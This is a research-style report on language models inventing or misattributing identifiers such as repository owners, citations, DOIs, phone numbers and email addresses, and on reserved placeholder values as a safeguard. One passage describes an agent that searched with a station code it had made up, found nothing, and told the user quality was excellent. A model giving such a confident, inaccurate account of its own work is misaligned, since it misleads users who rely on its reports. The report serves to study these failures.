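GitHub identifies each project by the owner's account name followed by the project's name, but people tend to remember only the project's name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a project's name and asked for the command that downloads it, so the models had to supply the owner. They asked each model 100 times about each of 15 projects, 9,000 requests in all, with no search tool.

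The models gave the wrong owner in an average of 92.4 percent of answers for ten recent projects, compared with 0.9 percent for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a recent project and a model, none of the 100 answers had the right owner. On the recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average error rate of 72.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never got an owner right.

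The 92.4 percent rate applies to hard cases. The study used only ten recent projects, all from GitHub's trending list, and most were probably too new to appear in the models' training data. It also counted every wrong owner, whether or not the account existed. Between 34 and 64 percent of the addresses used a real account unrelated to the project. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 assigned a project called vibe-kanban to Anthropic's own account in all 100 answers. In 27 percent of the answers about recent projects, the models gave an account that nobody had registered.

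The models did far better when they looked up the owner. Spira and colleagues also tested three models inside Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that can search the web. After a search, 93.4 percent of 939 addresses were correct, compared with only 4 of 442 without one. The models chose when to search, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to support the case for having models look things up.

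*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* counted several kinds of identifier in the same set of answers. It covers four models from 2024 or earlier (two from OpenAI and two based on Meta's Llama 3.1), so its rates are historical. The researchers turned each of about 105,000 Stack Overflow questions into four prompts, and added 20,010 prompts about GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically.

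| Identifier in the generated code | Share that was false, by model |
|---|---|
| Web domains | 1.67–3.35% |
| GitHub accounts | 5.83–18.04% |
| Packages, in five programming languages | 33.01–52.77% |
| Add-ons for GitHub Actions | 70–96% |

Some of the false domains were once real. The makers of a JavaScript package owned camanjs.com and let it expire, so GPT-4o-mini had reproduced an old address rather than invented one. The check also missed any made-up domain that somebody already owned. For both reasons, the domain figures don't show how often the models fabricated an address.

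The high rates of false package names come partly from how the researchers worded their prompts. Of the Python packages GPT-4o-mini named, 8.36 percent were false when they asked it a plain programming question, and 37.09 percent were false when they asked it to recommend a package for the same kind of problem.

### Web links and references

Dead links in chatbots' answers are similarly hard to classify, because a dead link may be invented or may point to a page that once existed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. A program requests each page. If the server replies that the page doesn't exist, the program searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If it finds no copy there, the link counts as hallucinated.

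The researchers call such links "likely" hallucinated because the archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed. The check can also miss hallucinated links, because an address the model guessed may happen to lead to a working page.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers ten systems, including some that search the web and write long reports. Depending on the system, between 5.4 and 18.5 percent of links did not work, and between 3.0 and 13.3 percent appeared never to have existed. For OpenAI's research agent, the figures were 10.1 and 3.5 percent, so about two thirds of its dead links had probably worked once.

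Web search alone doesn't guarantee working links. In a larger test with questions from 32 academic fields, three models produced 168,021 links, of which 8.22 percent did not work. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question, and 8.47 percent of them were dead, or about four per answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of dead links in this test, at 4.20 percent, although Google's research agent built on the same model had the highest rate in the other test.

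A scholarly reference is a kind of identifier, since it is meant to lead to one publication. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones.

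These rates are too high because some of the unmatched references were real. Naser had another language model search the web for 75 references that seemed to be missing from the databases, and it found 8 of them. The headline rates also count partial matches as false, even though 71 of the 75 partial matches in the sample were genuine.

In Naser's control group, the same models answered questions on the same topics without being asked for references, and none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The models invented references only when asked for them. Together with the jump in false packages when the prompt demanded one, this suggests that false identifiers come mostly from requests that call for an identifier, and that developers should test a placeholder default on those requests first.

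### Values in tool calls

In a tool call, an identifier is often a required field. Tzanis and Klontzas checked the calls that nine local models made in response to 2,126 biomedical requests, some of which left out a required value. They counted a value as invented if it appeared in neither the request nor the tool's description. Depending on the model and its settings, 5.5 to 19.7 percent of calls contained an invented value. These are lower bounds because the check missed numbers copied from the wrong part of the request.

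This test checks whether a value has a source, not whether it exists. It comes close to counting fabricated values, but a value without a source isn't necessarily wrong. Nor is it always harmful: a sensible analysis setting does no harm, though an email address that the user had not mentioned would be much more likely to.

Qwen3.8-27B invented missing values most often, at a rate of 62.1 percent with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on halved that rate. Eight of the nine models invented fewer missing values when they reasoned first. Google's Gemma 4 26B invented them in 99 of the 174 requests without reasoning and in 16 with it.

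Two of the smallest models invented no values with reasoning on, but they also failed to act on 24 and 37 percent of the complete requests. A model can avoid inventing values simply by doing less. The scoring also makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because it gave no credit for asking the user a question instead of making a call.

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, tested identifiers more directly, using simulated data from five kinds of factory and a warehouse. A user might ask about "the bonding station", and the model, Qwen3-32B, had to enter the station's code in a database query. In the simulated aircraft factory, that code was S4, which can't be guessed from the name. The field accepted any text, and the model invented a code, such as BOND-1 for the bonding station, in 31 of 72 queries (43 percent).

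When a model looks up a made-up code in a database, the empty result can be mistaken for good news. While Chethan was developing the system, the agent searched for defect reports from BOND-1, a code it had made up, found none, and told the user that the bonding station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

The same thing happened in the experiment, where 27 queries came back empty and the agent concluded there were no data or no problems. Chethan's text attributes all 27 to invented codes, but the results table lists them as a separate outcome of valid queries, so it's unclear how many of them invented codes caused. Chethan also warns against applying the 43 percent figure to other models.

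A reserved code would not have helped the factory, because it too would have matched no station and returned an empty result, and the agent could have drawn the same conclusion from it. Giving the model a list of valid codes to choose from did help, bringing the invented codes down to 0 of 72. The lists included extra information about each station, but Chethan thinks a bare list would have prevented most of the errors. Listing the valid codes is easy for a database with six stations, but listing every possible customer's phone number would be much harder.

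### Phone numbers and email addresses

None of these rates can be used to estimate the rate for phone numbers, because a model might be more or less careful with phone numbers than with package names. Usman found that the same model, filling in the same kind of form, can behave quite differently depending on the topic. When fields were compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up the public's reaction to a social-media post in 90 percent of trials, but it never made up the mood or words of a customer whose call nobody had transcribed.

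The closest thing to a direct measurement is *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that advises companies on how they appear in AI answers. The agency asked seven AI search products 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The products gave a number 91 percent of the time, and 64 percent of those numbers matched one on the named company's customer service pages.

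The title treats the other 36 percent as wrong, but a large company may have several working numbers. The agency got different numbers for one hotel group from different AI products, found still more on the group's website, and concedes that all of them may reach the company. The percentages are also hard to reconcile, because ChatGPT was supposedly the least accurate product at 68 percent, yet the average for all seven was 64 percent.

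When a product cited a page, the number appeared on that page 93 percent of the time. Most of the mismatched numbers therefore came from a source, often a third-party directory, and were not made up by the products. They may be outdated or misattributed, and a few may have come from scammers. At most about 7 percent of the cited numbers look fabricated, and some of those may have been on a page that later changed.

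If that pattern holds, a rule about reserved numbers would fix few errors by products that search the web, because they usually have a source. It would matter more for models that answer from memory. The agency did not test those models or any business as obscure as the hardware shop in Leeds.

Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) checked whether openly invented details matched real people, a step that other creators of synthetic data seem to have skipped. For *Privasis*, they used language models to write 1.4 million fictional records, such as medical histories and bank letters. They gave 100 of the profiles, with names, ages, phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, to a Google research agent and asked it to look for a match.

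None of the web addresses worked. The agent reported three exact matches and several possible ones, but the researchers checked them and found different ages, nationalities or contact details, and no matching email addresses. A second search, with GPT-5 and about 1,000 profiles, also found no real people.

This is good evidence that the models had not copied complete identities from their training data. It is much weaker evidence about phone numbers, because most people's mobile numbers don't appear on any public page. A number in a fictional bank letter could belong to a stranger even if a web search finds no match. Kim and colleagues did not call the numbers or send mail to the addresses, and doing so would have disturbed the people the check was meant to protect.

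Even if no profile in a random sample of 1,000 matches a real person, the true share of matches could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. In a collection of 1.4 million records, that would be roughly 4,000 people.

### Do models already use placeholders?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often models choose a reserved phone number or an example.com address without being asked. Such a count would help show how much the proposed default would change. If models already put 555-01 numbers in nine out of ten sample invoices, for example, the default would affect only the tenth.

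The closest figure for how often models use placeholders without being told to comes from the GitHub addresses. Five of the six models Spira and colleagues tested gave an obvious placeholder for the owner, such as "username" or "<owner>", in up to 12 percent of answers. For one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "username" half the time. Overall, models gave a false owner far more often than a placeholder.

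Some of the other stand-ins were less safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash most often gave "johndoe" as the owner of one project and "someuser" as the owner of another. Both look like dummy names to a person, but neither is reserved, and both fit the format of an ordinary GitHub account, so a real user could have either one.

Researchers could easily do a similar count for phone numbers. They could ask a model for a thousand sample invoices, a thousand short stories and the phone numbers of a thousand shops, then compare every phone number in the answers with the regulators' lists of reserved numbers. A random number is so rarely a reserved one that even ten reserved numbers in a thousand invoices would show that the model had learned to use them.

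Only reserved values should count. An email address at company.com, for example, looks fake, but company.com is an ordinary domain that somebody can own.

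## How often a false identifier reaches a real person

A fabricated phone number disturbs somebody only if the number is in use and a chatbot user dials it. The United States publishes figures on how many numbers are in use, but there are none on how many users dial the numbers chatbots give them. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from a few people who received such calls.

### Three people who got a company's calls

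In June 2025, Barry Smethurst asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the customer service number of TransPennine Express, a train company in the north of England. The assistant gave him a private individual's number. The OECD's incident register treats the case as a leak of personal data in its entry *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*. Meta said the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the train company's.

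Those two facts suggest different origins for the number. Hundreds of five-digit prefixes are in use for British mobile phones, so a number picked up from an unrelated web page would seldom have the right one. But if the assistant had recalled the prefix and made up the other six digits, it would seldom have produced a number that its owner had put online. It may have started with the train company's number and finished with the ending of another number it had seen. That would be closer to misattribution than to fabrication, though nobody outside Meta can check whether it happened.

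In the second, clearer case, strangers seeking help with the payment app PayBox began contacting Daniel Abraham, a software developer in Israel, in March 2026 because Google's Gemini had given out his number. MIT Technology Review reported this in May and also covered research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. That research is still under way, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

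Abraham's number had appeared online in 2015, so Gemini had probably misattributed it. When Gizmodo reporter Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for his own number, it gave an outdated one that seemed to come from a single document, a PDF of a records request he had made in 2016. He then asked for a California number and got the number of a different Matt Novak, in the Los Angeles area. The proposed default might not have prevented any of these answers, since each number probably had a source.

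The third case is a Spanish engineer whose mobile number Gemini and ChatGPT gave out for several unrelated businesses. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, identifies him only as Fernando and reports that he received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026, including ones about an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a mango delivery in Toledo and car cleaning. When Fernando could find out which assistant the person had used, it was nearly always Gemini Flash, a small, fast version of Google's model. The exception was a Russian cook looking for work, who had got the number from ChatGPT.

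Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that the assistants found it on business pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, suggests instead that the models generated it without any such record. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that a Google search for the number found nothing and that Google said it might be a hallucination. Neither detail settles whether the models copied the number or invented it, since an old page may have disappeared after the models were trained on it, and people use "hallucination" for both kinds of error.

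Two companies' models gave the same number, which is hard to explain if both made it up. About 100 million Spanish mobile numbers begin with 6, so two models choosing digits at random with equal probability would almost never agree. Either they learned the number from a common source or they share a strong preference for certain digits. However, a former owner's listing would normally connect the number with one line of business, and Fernando's callers wanted several. A website template or a careless directory could have attached one sample number to many businesses, but nobody has reported finding such a page. Misattribution seems more likely here too, though much less certain than in Abraham's case.

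These cases would look much the same whether or not most false phone numbers are misattributed. A model that has learned a wrong link between a number and a business may repeat it to everyone who asks, so the number's owner gets several calls and starts to wonder why. A fabricated number may come up only once. Whoever gets that call assumes the caller misdialled and forgets about it, so no journalist hears of it. Misattributed numbers are therefore overrepresented in newspaper reports, and a placeholder default wouldn't prevent them.

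### The arithmetic for an American number

The chance that a fabricated phone number leads to a call to a bystander is roughly *a* × *u*, where *a* is the share of numbers that belong to somebody and *u* is the share of users who dial the number they get. This assumes that users are equally likely to dial any number they get.

The value of *a* comes from *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), a report by the FCC, the American telecoms regulator. Phone companies reported that at the end of 2024 they held 1,787 million numbers and had assigned 1,038 million of them to customers, or 58.1 percent. The report's opening summary gives 53.1 percent, but the totals in its tables support the higher figure.

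This percentage covers only numbers that phone companies had already received, and a model might invent one outside those blocks. Google's list of American area codes has more than 350 entries, each with room for about 8 million numbers, or some 2.8 billion in all. About 37 percent of that total is assigned. A model that put random digits after a real area code would hit a customer's number about that often. A model that had learned which exchanges are in use would hit one closer to 58 percent of the time.

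Nobody has measured *u*, so the table uses three assumed values. It shows how many calls to bystanders would result from 1,000 fabricated American numbers if each user who dialled called once.

| Share of users who dial | If 37% of the numbers are in use | If 58% are in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 37 | 58 |
| 50% | 185 | 290 |

The uncertainty about *u* matters far more than the uncertainty about *a*. Someone who asks for a shop's number probably means to call it, so *u* could be high for factual answers. It is close to zero for the phone number on a sample invoice, but software can raise it. If a programmer loads fifty dummy customers with ordinary American numbers into an app that texts every new customer, *u* is 100 percent, and the app texts between 19 and 29 numbers that belong to somebody.

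An assigned number doesn't always reach a person. The FCC warns that numbers and phone lines don't match one to one, since an office may have many numbers for a few lines, and some numbers serve alarm systems and other machines. But mobile companies typically give each subscriber one number, and they had assigned a higher share of their numbers, 79.7 percent. In Australia the share is higher still, at 86 percent of the mobile numbers beginning with 04.

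Location matters as well. Customers were using 77.4 percent of the phone companies' numbers in Washington, D.C., and 60.8 percent in California, but only 34.0 percent in North Dakota. A made-up San Francisco number is therefore considerably more likely to ring than a made-up Fargo number.

American regulators have deliberately raised these shares to avoid running out of area codes. Phone companies used to receive local numbers 10,000 at a time, even in places where they had only a few customers. In many areas, regulators began handing out blocks of 1,000 instead. Customers now use 61.7 percent of the numbers in these blocks. The FCC calculates that the share would be only 32.0 percent if the companies had received 10,000 numbers each time. Reducing waste leaves fewer unused numbers, so a number that a model invents is more likely to belong to a real customer.

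Unused numbers also come back into use. When a customer gives up a number, the phone company keeps it out of service for 45 to 90 days if it belonged to a household and up to a year if it belonged to a business. About 72 million American numbers were being held this way at the end of 2024. If a model writes one of them into a brochure, the number may be out of service when the business checks it and belong to a new subscriber by the time customers start calling.

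These percentages apply only to fabricated numbers. A misattributed number nearly always belongs to somebody, so it leads to more calls to bystanders per error. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 false numbers, half misattributed and half fabricated, and users are equally likely to dial either kind. All 50 misattributed numbers would have owners, as would 29 of the 50 fabricated ones at the 58 percent rate. Replacing every fabricated number with a reserved one would then prevent 29 of every 79 calls to bystanders, or about 37 percent. If nine in ten false numbers were misattributed, it would prevent only about 6 percent.

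Misattribution shouldn't arise with openly invented numbers, such as those in the programmer's test file, because nobody asked for a real company's number. Nearly all the risk from these numbers comes from collisions.

### Cards, email addresses and references

An invented phone number is unusually likely to belong to someone, while an invented payment card number is very unlikely to. Of the 10,000 trillion possible sixteen-digit numbers, only one in ten passes the Luhn check. Even if everyone on earth had a dozen cards, only about one in 10,000 of the numbers that pass would belong to a card. A model that copied the opening digits of a real bank's cards would match real cards more often, because banks issue cards within certain ranges. But online shops usually also require the expiry date and security code, so all three details would usually have to match before a bystander was charged.

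The share of invented email addresses that reach a real person varies with the domain and the name before the @. An address at a domain nobody owns reaches no one until somebody registers the domain, as people did with about 1 percent of the package names in Churilov's study within six months. At a large provider such as Gmail, a common name followed by two digits could easily be taken, while a random string of twenty letters almost certainly isn't. Models asked to invent a customer tend to use a common name with digits, because it looks like an address a person would choose.

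Researchers have also seen collisions with the identifiers in scholarly references. A DOI is a permanent code that leads to one publication, and medical papers usually also have a PubMed identifier, a number in the US government's index of biomedical literature. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply a missing reference, including a DOI or PubMed identifier, for each of 69 passages from medical papers.

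In 12.0 percent of 24,518 responses, the title belonged to a real paper but no identifier led to it. Some of these identifiers led to a different paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, with the PubMed identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Another gave the correct title of a paper on immunotherapy, with the identifier of a paper on economics.

The 12.0 percent includes identifiers that led nowhere, so it is not a collision rate. It also excludes the 55.4 percent of responses in which the title matched no paper, though some of those may have had somebody else's identifier too. In an earlier audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues also flagged thousands of suspicious references whose titles and authors were invented and whose identifiers belonged to unrelated work. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

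How often an invented identifier matches a real one depends again on what share of the possible identifiers is in use. PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so most numbers below the latest one lead to a paper. In a DOI, the publisher chooses everything after the slash. If it numbers its papers in sequence, a wrong digit may lead to a neighbouring paper, but if it uses long irregular codes, a wrong character usually leads nowhere. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that models occasionally wrote correctly formatted but invalid DOIs.

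A wrong DOI won't wake anyone at night, but it may give the orthodontists an undeserved citation. A reader who follows the link loses a few minutes, or gives up and trusts a reference that doesn't exist. An invalid DOI is better for that reader because they learn at once that something is wrong.

A working DOI doesn't prove that the paper is genuine, either. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) identifies 1,655 records under the names of invented researchers, with real DOIs, false publication dates and journals that don't exist. Each DOI is registered and leads to the right record, but everything else in the record is made up.

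### Many errors on one number

The multiplication above gives an average number of calls but not their distribution, which matters because twenty calls to one person are much more disruptive than one call each to twenty people. The South Korean whose number appeared in *Squid Game* got thousands of calls a day because every viewer saw the same digits. A chatbot that keeps giving out the same number can cause this problem on a smaller scale.

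Hernández-Orallo's explanation for Fernando's calls is that language models don't produce digits with perfect randomness, so some combinations may come up repeatedly. Suppose a model writes a seven-digit number one digit at a time. If all ten digits are equally likely at every place, any particular number comes up once in 10 million answers. If one digit at each place has a probability of 30 percent, the number made up of those digits comes up once in about 4,600 answers. At 80 percent, it comes up in about 21 of every 100 answers.

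The numbers a real model produces most often would change with the question, since a pharmacy in Madrid and a restaurant in Seville give it different text to continue. That makes it harder to explain how one mobile number came up for so many kinds of business, but it doesn't rule the hypothesis out. A developer could test it at little cost by turning off web search, asking for the mobile numbers of a few thousand invented Spanish businesses, and checking whether any numbers kept appearing and whether Fernando's was among them.

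So far, there is better evidence about names than about digits. *The Ghost Couple* shows that models asked to make up an expert or the hero of a story repeatedly use a few names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. These names change when a company releases a new version of its model. They also come in groups, so a model that has used one is more likely to use the name that usually appears with it. Real people have these names, so an email address built from one of them at a large provider is more likely to have an owner than one built from a rare name. A model may also give the same address to different users.

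A preference can also spread from one model to another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote training data for other models on five unrelated subjects, and the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in all five. A model trained on such data can learn to invent the same person. If phone numbers spread this way, two companies' models could often produce the same number, one that had never belonged to any business. That would fit Fernando's case, but it is a guess.

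Topaz and colleagues provide some evidence that invented identifiers don't cluster strongly on a few values. For fifty passages, they knew which false reference had appeared in print. When the 26 models filled in the same missing reference, their identifiers matched the published false ones only 0.1 percent of the time. Models that invented a reference generally invented a new one. However, nobody knows what produced the published references, and the comparison doesn't show how often a single model repeated itself. The fifty passages also covered different topics, whereas a model could give the same phone number for any shop.

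The table below shows what changes when many calls go to the same fabricated number. It assumes that users make 100 calls to fabricated American numbers and that 58 percent of numbers are in use. In the first column, every call goes to a different number. In the other two, 20 calls go to one number and the other 80 all go to different numbers.

| | All different | 20 calls to a number in use | 20 calls to an unused number |
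|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach somebody's number | 58 | 66 | 46 |
| People who get at least one call | 58 | 47 | 46 |
| Most calls to one person | 1 | 20 | 1 |

If the favourite is as likely as any other number to be in use, the average is 58 calls however concentrated the errors are. When they are concentrated on one number, nobody may notice anything, or one person may have to change their number. When they are spread evenly, 58 people each have a minor annoyance, and none has a reason to complain to the company.

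Eight known contacts probably mean many more wrong answers, since not everyone who gets a number uses it. If one in ten people who got Fernando's number had written or called, the assistants would have given it out about 80 times. Gemini Flash accounted for a large share of the contacts, but this doesn't show that it had the highest error rate, because a model that answers more questions about pharmacies will also give more wrong numbers for them. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, does argue that small, fast models are more likely to fill gaps with inventions. Topaz and colleagues' results for references are consistent with this. An older Gemini Flash gave a real paper with a working identifier in 13.1 percent of responses, compared with 34.6 percent for the larger Gemini Pro.

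Errors that repeatedly give out the same number are easier to stop once someone reports them. Petrini says that Fernando can use European data protection law to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. A filter that blocks it in answers about businesses would help him whether the models had memorized the number or made it up. This kind of filter can't protect people who each get a single call, because the company wouldn't know which numbers to block, so their protection has to come before the model writes the number.

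### What the person who asked gives away

A false identifier can also expose the person who uses it. One woman messaged Fernando on WhatsApp, thinking she was writing to a clinic, to ask for prices and information about a laser treatment for menopause symptoms. Pérez Colomé reports that her name and photograph came with the message and that Fernando blocked her straight away. Because an assistant had given her the number, she had told a stranger about her health and had to rely on his discretion.

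The others had smaller losses. The pharmacy's customer, who had been waiting eight days for an order and wanted her money back, complained to the wrong person. The cook's application went to an engineer. The number's format gave neither of them any reason to doubt it, and a reply on WhatsApp looks like confirmation that a number works.

A false identifier sometimes leads to a fraudster who wants to be contacted. Rueda quotes Petrini on cases in which Google's AI summaries displayed false customer service numbers that fraudsters had planted online. The proposed default would not apply to these numbers because they came from a source and were not invented by the model.

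When the model has no source for a number, giving a reserved one protects the user's privacy and keeps a stranger from being disturbed. WhatsApp registers an account only after its owner receives a code at the number, and nobody can receive a code at a number that no phone company assigns. A patient who tried to message a clinic at a reserved number would find no account there, and the details of the treatment would stay on the patient's phone. They would also stay there if the assistant had said that it didn't have the clinic's number.

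## Where reserved identifiers run out or fail

The patient's message to the clinic reaches no one because Ofcom set the number aside and no phone company can assign it. Many other kinds of identifier have no reserved values, or too few to fill a test file. People then use values that only look reserved, and the owners of several domains used this way have received strangers' private mail. Even with example.com, which is reserved, Outlook once directed users to a Japanese manufacturer's mail servers.

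### Countries without fictional phone numbers

A model can use reserved phone numbers only where a regulator has published some. France and Germany have, as have the countries already described. India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, where nearly half the world's people live, don't appear to have published any. But a range may be in a numbering plan that few people outside the country have read, so a developer should ask the regulators.

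A phone number's reservation applies only within one numbering plan, as an Australian found out after *The Far Side* used the same number for Satan. A novelist in Mumbai who needs a mobile number for a detective therefore can't safely use 07700 900123, which Ofcom reserves for drama. Indian mobile numbers have ten digits and begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9, and callers can put a 0 in front, so a reader in Mumbai who dialled that number might reach a subscriber there. Writing it as +44 7700 900123 makes it safe but gives the detective a British number.

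The novelist would do better with a number with some digits hidden, such as 98XXX XXXXX, or one that is a digit short. An unused prefix is riskier because the regulator may later assign it to subscribers. An AI company could also rent a block of Indian numbers, leave them unconnected and let its models use them, much as Google keeps domains for its writers.

These tricks don't work for a programmer whose sign-up form accepts only well-formed Indian phone numbers, since any number the form accepts might belong to somebody. The programmer can use their own number in every row, if the software allows repeats, or turn off the app's text messages before loading invented numbers.

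### Ranges that are too small

Each American area code has 100 reserved phone numbers, enough to give fifty dummy customers one each. But if a model picks numbers at random, a list of twelve has about an even chance of containing a repeat, and a list of fifty almost certainly contains one. Many customer databases reject a second account with the same phone number, so the model should count through the range or write code that does. Australia has only 30 reserved mobile numbers, so some customers in a list of fifty would need landline numbers.

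American Social Security numbers have the smallest reserved set. According to Axon Toolbox's *United States Social Security Number (SSN) Validator & Test Numbers*, the Social Security Administration reserves only ten, 987-65-4320 to 987-65-4329, for use in advertising. That is too few to give each employee in an eleven-person payroll file a different number.

For longer files, a model could use Social Security numbers that begin with 666. The Social Security Administration's *Which Social Security numbers are invalid?* (2011) stated that the agency had never assigned a number beginning with 000, 666 or any three digits in the 900s. About 990,000 numbers begin with 666 and otherwise follow the rules for valid numbers. Software that applies those rules would reject these numbers, but it would also reject the ten numbers reserved for advertising, because they begin with 987.

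### Names, street addresses and handles

Nobody can reserve a personal name. An invented name does harm when the details around it narrow it down to one real person. If a model writes a story about a corrupt dentist in a real town and gives the dentist a rare surname, only one real dentist may fit. A common name is safer because thousands of people may share it.

An invented email address that uses a common name at a large provider probably already belongs to somebody. A model that invents a customer called Anna Smith should keep the name and put the address at example.com.

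Street addresses have no reserved set either. Google's 1800 Amphibious Blvd is imaginary, but no authority guarantees that it will stay so. Dummy addresses can also turn out to be real places. In *Deleteduser.com*, a forum discussion that the user fanf started, one participant shows how a company might overwrite a customer's details with "non-personal" ones, including 1060 W Addison St in Chicago, the address of the baseball stadium Wrigley Field. In fiction, an invented street in an invented town avoids the problem. If software checks addresses against a postal database, the programmer can use their own office's address.

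Social media platforms have no shared list of account names reserved for examples, and each company decides which names to block. A handle that is unclaimed when the model writes it can belong to somebody the next day. In a mock-up, @[HANDLE] is safer than an invented name, and a novelist can describe a post without giving the handle.

### Mailboxes at real providers

If an invented Gmail address belongs to a real person, that person may receive strangers' sensitive mail. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes the mail sent to a short Gmail address that Krebs has had since the service was new. Strangers used it to open accounts with tax-preparation companies, password managers and banks. More than three dozen people gave it as the backup for their own email accounts, so Krebs could have taken over those accounts. For several years, Krebs also received monthly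 statements about the retirement savings of a man in India.

A reader who commented on the article had chosen an email address that looks obviously fake, and once got about thirty notifications in a batch, apparently because somebody had set up accounts for a whole group. A model that fills a test file with such addresses could easily cause the same problem. A small error in an address can also send messages to the wrong person. Which?, the British consumer organisation, gives the example of a form that records joe.1.bloggs as joe.bloggs.

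The damage grows quickly if software uses one mailbox as a default. TIME reports that a fault at Google once made a link in its search results open a new email already addressed to a Californian man. He received about 500 blank emails an hour.

A programmer who needs test addresses that can receive mail can create them from their own address. Gmail ignores a plus sign and anything after it in the username, so adding +customer1, +customer2 and so on creates as many addresses as needed, all delivering to the same inbox. The model has to ask for the programmer's address first, and some sign-up forms reject plus signs.

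### Package names

Neither PyPI nor npm appears to reserve package names for examples in the way that IANA reserves domains. Both registries block some names for other reasons. PyPI blocks the names of modules that come with Python, for instance, and npm blocks node_modules, the name of the folder where it installs packages. A model should therefore assume that anyone could register my-package and publish malware under it.

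For sample code, a visible blank such as [PACKAGE NAME] is better. Package names can't contain square brackets, so an install command with this blank in it should fail before it downloads anything. A company can also publish an empty package under its own account and use that package's name in its examples.

### Values that only look reserved

Some values that look like placeholders are not reserved. The IETF reserved the ending .test but not the domain test.com, and the phone number 555-1234 was already in use in two area codes in 1994. Writers and programmers pick such values because they assume that nobody uses them.

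Security researcher Cory Solovewicz owns noreply.net and noreply.us and sees nearly 700 attempts a day to send email there, according to Spam Resource (2026), a blog about email delivery. The blog's author gets more than 600 a day at a similar domain, mostly from well-known brands, because people type addresses at that domain into sign-up forms. An AI agent filling in such a form could do the same. The domain's owner could then request a new password and take over the account.

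Chet Faliszek, a programmer in Seattle, bought donotreply.com in 2000. Companies put the domain in the return address of messages they didn't want customers to answer, but customers answered anyway. He received mail from Capital One and Merrill Lynch, along with one bank's network diagrams and data about its security weaknesses, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008). Consumerist reports that he gave up warning most of the companies because they kept threatening to sue him.

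People also invent domains that nobody has registered. Fiserv, a large American supplier of banking software, used defaultinstitution.com as a placeholder for each bank's own domain. Abraham Vegh, another security researcher, noticed it in an email from his bank in 2020 and bought it for a few dollars, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021). He then received customers' replies and bounced messages, some of which included the amount of a transfer and the last four digits of an account number. Fiserv said the placeholder had stayed in five clients' emails by mistake.

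With example.com, the mistake would still have confused customers, but nobody could have registered the domain and collected their replies. One person who commented on the article had received pay notices for years from a sender careless enough to use payables@example.com.

Some companies "delete" a customer by changing the customer's email address to one at deleteduser.com, a domain that somebody later bought for $15. At least three organisations sent personal data there within the first hour. A participant in the *Deleteduser.com* discussion suggests this might happen when a hotel manager leaves and the company overwrites the manager's address, but the system keeps sending reports with guests' names to the new one. Another participant recommends using a subdomain of the company's own domain, with a mail server that accepts the messages, so that the company notices its error.

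Labelling a real value as an example doesn't make it safe. In 1938 a company in Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in the wallets it sold. The card had red print and the word "specimen" across the front, but the number, 078-05-1120, belonged to an executive's secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher. Over the years more than 40,000 people claimed it as their own, and 12 were still using it in 1977.

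### When a reserved value reaches somebody

Microsoft's error with example.com shows how a properly reserved value can fail. The domain's null MX record didn't help, because Outlook wasn't delivering mail. It was using a Microsoft service to find the server where example.com users log in. According to the debugging data reproduced in *Microsoft mishandling example.com*, the service looked for settings published by the domain, found none, and fell back on an entry in its own database that named two of Sumitomo Electric's servers.

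The entry dated from February 3, 2020, and was labeled "seeatest". Microsoft had not collected it from users, so somebody had probably added it by hand. The fault appeared on different computers and networks, including a new Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud.

After researchers drew attention to the problem in January 2026, Microsoft stopped the service from suggesting any servers for example.com and said it was still investigating. TechRadar found no sign that the error had exposed real users' credentials.

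Participants in the *Deleteduser.com* discussion disagreed about how far to trust example.com. One argued that whoever runs its servers could change how they handle mail, so a company shouldn't rely on them to protect personal data. Others recommended an address ending in .invalid, which is safer if the software accepts it.

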